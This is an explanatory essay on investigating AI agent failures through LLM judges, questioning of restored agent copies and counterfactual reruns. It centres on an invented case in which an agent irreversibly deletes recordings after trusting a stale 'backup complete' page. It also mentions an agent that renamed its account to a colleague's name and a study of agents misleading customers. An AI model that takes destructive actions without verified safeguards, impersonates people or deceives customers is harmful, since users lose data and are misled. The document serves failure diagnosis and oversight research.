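In the backup case, the engineer finds the recordings gone, and an investigator has to explain why the agent deleted them. She has the transcript, the saved prompts and a test copy of the server. She first uses an LLM judge and then questions copies of the agent. The answers, counts and quotations from this case below are invented.

### What a judge would report

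Suppose the agent's visible reasoning is brief. After opening the log at step 3, it writes, "Copies go to the archive drive." After opening the status page at step 9, it writes, "Backup complete, so the folder is safe to delete."

A judge that sees only the transcript might pass this run, because the agent checked for a backup before deleting anything. Even if the judge notices the failed backup in the log, it may conclude that the failure was resolved. Barke and colleagues instruct their judge to find the first failure and then look ahead for evidence that it was resolved. A judge following these instructions could take "Backup complete" on the stale page as that evidence, making the same mistake as the agent.

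*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) reports a similar result with older models. The agent tracked electricity demand in Germany, and language models explained its beliefs to an operator. The researchers corrupted the agent's readings by 600 megawatts per step, which shifted its estimate by 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations written during this period flagged a problem, so the operator would have read fluent accounts of a false belief. The shift may have been hard to spot because it was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity.

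The investigator now tells the judge the true state, which is that the page described last week's backup and that no complete copy existed at step 10. The judge reports:

> The decisive step was step 9, where the agent relied on an outdated status page although the log had recorded a failed backup. The failure belongs to the category "misinterpretation of tool output."

This diagnosis is useful because it identifies the stale page and the contrary evidence. From this alone, the engineer could add a date to the page. But the category is doubtful, since the agent reported the page's wording correctly. The word "although" also doesn't explain why the agent deleted the folder despite the log line, which is the main question. The agent may have overlooked the line, assumed that somebody had since rerun the backup, or known that there was no backup and deleted the folder anyway, and the transcript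 fits all three explanations.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause from a coincidence. They propose testing any claim that part of an agent's history caused a failure by restoring a saved state, changing only that part and letting the agent continue.

### Questions before and after the page

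The investigator restores the agent's prompt from just before it opened the status page and from just after the page arrived. She puts each question to 20 fresh copies of the agent.

For the question about deletion, she asks whether the server will keep the deleted files. According to the agent's standing instructions, it won't. She doesn't ask whether anyone could recover the recordings tomorrow, because an agent that trusts the page would say yes, expecting to restore them from the backup, and that answer would look like a wrong forecast about deletion.

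| Question | Correct answer | Correct before the page (invented) | Correct after the page (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What status does the page show? | Complete | Not asked | 20 of 20 |
| What does the log imply about last night's backup? | It failed and is unusable | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Does a complete backup exist? | No | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Will the server keep the deleted files? | No | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

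Before the page, eight copies didn't answer "no" to the third question. Seven of them said they didn't know, which is sensible because the log doesn't show what happened to last week's backup. After the page, 18 copies said a complete backup existed, although most could still report that last night's backup had failed.

The next table gives the likely diagnosis for each pattern of answers after the page.

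| Status on the page | Meaning of the log | Whether a backup exists | Whether the server keeps files | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Either | Wrong | Either | Misread cue (Level 1) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Either | Cue read correctly but trusted, with the contrary log line missed (Level 1) or misunderstood (Level 2) |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Either | Contradiction not connected (Level 2) |
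| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Consequence not foreseen (Level 3) |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Everything known and the action taken anyway, which is a failure of decision and not of SA |

The backup agent fits the third row. It may never have compared the log with the page, or it may have compared them and assumed a rerun. The investigator can ask more copies of the agent how they explain the difference between the log and the page. She should not ask whether somebody reran the backup, because that would suggest the explanation to them. Even without that hint, a copy may connect the log and the page only because she asked about them.

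Whether a failure comes from a false belief or a bad decision can affect which fix will work. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studied agents that ask their users unnecessary questions, such as which draft they mean. In four of the five model families it examined, the models' activations correctly represented how ambiguous the request was even when the agent asked needlessly, but this representation had no causal effect on the decision to ask. In the fifth family, Phi-4, the needless questions followed from a different belief about the request. Clearer requests might help Phi-4, but would probably do little for the other four.

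A model can also have worked out more than its wrong answers show. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play poker and other games with hidden information. In four of five tests, activation probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models' own answers did. Playing optimally on the recovered information would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games. These results don't prove that the models could use that information, but an investigator with access to the agent's activations should check them before concluding from a wrong answer that the agent didn't know the right one.

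### Rerunning the decision

The answers suggest that the agent deleted the recordings because it wrongly believed a backup existed. To test this, the investigator reruns the agent from just after the page arrived, 20 times in each of four conditions.

| Sentence added to the history | Runs that delete the folder (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 |
| The date on which somebody installed the server | 13 of 20 |
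| "The log records that last night's backup failed." | 11 of 20 |
| "No complete backup of the recordings exists." | 3 of 20 |

The correction reduces the deletion rate from 70% to 15%, a difference of 55 percentage points. The usual approximation for its uncertainty starts with the standard error:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.13

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or roughly 30 to 80 points. This approximation is poor for small samples. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which presents a tool for rerunning agents from a chosen step, uses Wilson intervals for single proportions, which are more reliable. The Wilson intervals for the deletion rate here are 48% to 85% without the correction and 5% to 36% with it. Combining them by Newcombe's standard method gives a difference of 25 to 73 points. The correction clearly lowers the deletion rate,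 but 20 runs per condition are too few to show whether it does so by 25 points or by 73.

#### Why a neutral sentence is necessary

An agent may do better on a second attempt regardless of what the investigator adds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restarted failed runs in a simulated online shop from a randomly chosen step and repeated the agent's original action there. The agents succeeded in 27.7% of these reruns without any help.

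In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a neutral note directly. They paused a planning task at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, then let two other models continue. They measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct.

| Change to the history | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| None, apart from filler text | 50% |
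| A neutral note | 51% |
| A note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 66% |
| The agent's earlier action rewritten as if it had entered the correct value | 44% |

The neutral note made almost no difference, so the content of the truthful note probably produced the gain. In the last row, rewriting the agent's action put the correct value in its history but left the wrong value in the environment, and the models did worse than with no correction. The two edits also differed in position and apparent author, so the experiment doesn't show exactly why the rewrite did worse. The investigator's safest course is to add her sentence as a note and leave the earlier steps unchanged.

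In the backup case, the neutral sentence leads to 13 deletions, about as many as with no sentence. Compared with the neutral sentence, the correction has an effect of 50 points, with an interval of about 20 to 70.

#### What the reruns leave open

The correction would work both for an agent that had overlooked the log line and for one that had read it but trusted the newer page. The reminder of the log helps distinguish these cases, because it should prevent most deletions if the agent had overlooked the line. With the reminder, there were 11 deletions instead of 14. The interval for that difference runs from 14 percentage points more deletions to 41 fewer, so the reminder may have done nothing or helped a great deal. It helped less than the full correction, which fits an agent that knew about the failure but didn't draw the right conclusion.

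The reruns don't show where the false belief came from, but the agent's answers before and after it read the page suggest that the page was the source. The investigator can test this by changing "complete" to "failed" on the page and rerunning the agent.

Pakhomov and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. They froze agents just after a change to a database, undid the change, and varied whether the tool's message reported success or failure. The models that continued from there completed 28% of tasks after the false report of success and 45% after the true report of failure. When the change was left in place, a false report of failure reduced completed tasks from 49% to 38%. Making agents distrust every report of success would therefore do harm when the report is true.

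The reruns also show how often the agent tends to delete the folder, but the original deletion was a single event. When no sentence was added, the agent spared the folder in six of 20 runs, so chance played a part in the loss of the recordings.

All of this assumes that the restored run behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested that assumption on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but they diverged from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. An investigator who only compares copies with each other would miss such a fault, so she also needs to compare an unedited copy with the original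 run.

### What each method requires

| | LLM judge | Questions and reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The transcript, plus the true state if a cue may be false | Saved prompts and the correct answer to every question |
| Access to the agent | None | The same model and settings |
| Restorable environment | Not needed | Not needed for questions, but needed for most reruns |
| Model calls in the backup case (invented) | One or two | 140 questions and 80 reruns |
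| Unforeseen failures | Can notice anything in the transcript | Finds only what somebody asks about |
| Typical errors | A plausible account of a belief that the judge can't check, or trust in the same false cue | An answer that the copy worked out on the spot, or a badly chosen question |

The judge's advantage is that it needs no questions prepared in advance. In their study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner through a company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. An analyst would be very unlikely to prepare a question about whether the agent had renamed its account, but a reader of the transcript would almost certainly notice that it had.

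Asking questions takes less equipment than doing reruns, but the investigator can run part of the belief correction test without the server. Since deletion was the agent's next action, she can give a copy the usual list of tools and record which one it requests, without carrying out the request. This doesn't work if the copy asks to look inside the backup folder, because she then needs a way to give it a realistic answer.

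Shah's software uses simulated tools and doesn't cover real tools with side effects. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns the task where it can, and for web browsing it uses a language model to predict whether the changed run would have succeeded. That prediction takes little compute, but it comes from another judge, so it can't settle a dispute about the first judge's verdict.

### Studies that come close

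No published study of failures caused by false cues appears to have both questioned agents during a run and had a judge diagnose the same failures. Studies of deception face a related problem, because calling a false statement a lie requires evidence that the agent knew it was false. The judge in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) receives the true company policy and the customer's actual entitlement, and must quote any false claim the agent made. However, that paper covers agents that mislead customers, which is a different problem from agents acting on a misleading status page.

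In the closest comparison, *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) compared a judge with reruns. They planted a false fact in the results of one search by an agent that answers questions in several steps, let the agent continue, and had each method identify the affected search. The rerun method repaired one search at a time and asked for a new answer with the other results unchanged. When the false fact was in the second search, the judge was right in 49% of 51 failures and the rerun method in 59%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The judge used about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) per correct diagnosis and the rerun method about 5,750. Both methods received the correct final answer, which an investigator may not have.

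Another version, which repaired a search and let the agent redo everything after it, found the right search in only 14% of the same failures. It tried the earliest search first and stopped as soon as the agent succeeded, so it would have picked the wrong search if the agent recovered by luck. Pothuru and colleagues had not yet run the control in which the agent continues without a repair.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the judge's diagnosis as a hypothesis by editing the plan or instruction that the judge identified as the cause and rerunning the agents from that point. This confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses, depending on the task, and left the rest undecided. A successful edit shows that the failure could be repaired at that point, but it doesn't identify a false belief, because a better instruction can help an agent succeed even if it still misunderstands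 the situation.

### Letting the judge choose the moments

Questioning 20 copies at every step of a long run would be wasteful, so a judge can first narrow down which steps to question. The evidence that a judge can do this comes from transcripts alone. *BLADE* (2026) traces how information passes between agents and then audits selected handovers for misuse. On three sets of failed runs, selective auditing matched or beat auditing every handover while examining 13% to 23% of the handovers.

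A combined procedure could work as follows:

1. The harness saves every prompt during the run, and a snapshot of the environment before each irreversible action.
2. After a failure, the judge reads the transcript alongside the true state. It lists the steps at which the agent received information that conflicts with the true state or with something the agent saw earlier, and gives rival explanations for each.
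3. The investigator adds a question set that she wrote before the failure, and a fixed moment just before each irreversible action.
4. Fresh copies answer the questions before and after each chosen step.
5. The investigator runs a belief correction test, with a neutral sentence, on the explanation that the answers favour.

In the backup case, the judge would probably pick step 3 (the log) and step 9 (the page), and the fixed rule would add the moment before step 10 (the deletion). This requires four saved prompts, from before and after the log and before and after the page. The last of these is also the prompt from before the deletion.

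The third step protects against a judge that picks the wrong point in the run. In Canale and Soulis's study, judges read a failed run and chose one action to replace, and the original agent then continued from there. The best of the 13 models raised the agents' success rate by 51 percentage points over reruns with the original action, so judges can often find a useful action to change. But when GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. Running the judge several times and questioning copies at every step it picks would make the result depend less on a single diagnosis.

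Sometimes the judge will find nothing suspicious. If copies answer a question correctly early in the run but wrongly at the end, the investigator can question copies from the midpoint, then from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. In a run of 100 steps, the investigator will find a step where the answer changes in about seven rounds. If the answer changes more than once, this may not be the change that mattered.

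She should also ask copies from runs in which the agent kept the folder the same questions. If those copies are just as confident that a backup exists, the false belief alone can't explain why this agent deleted the recordings.
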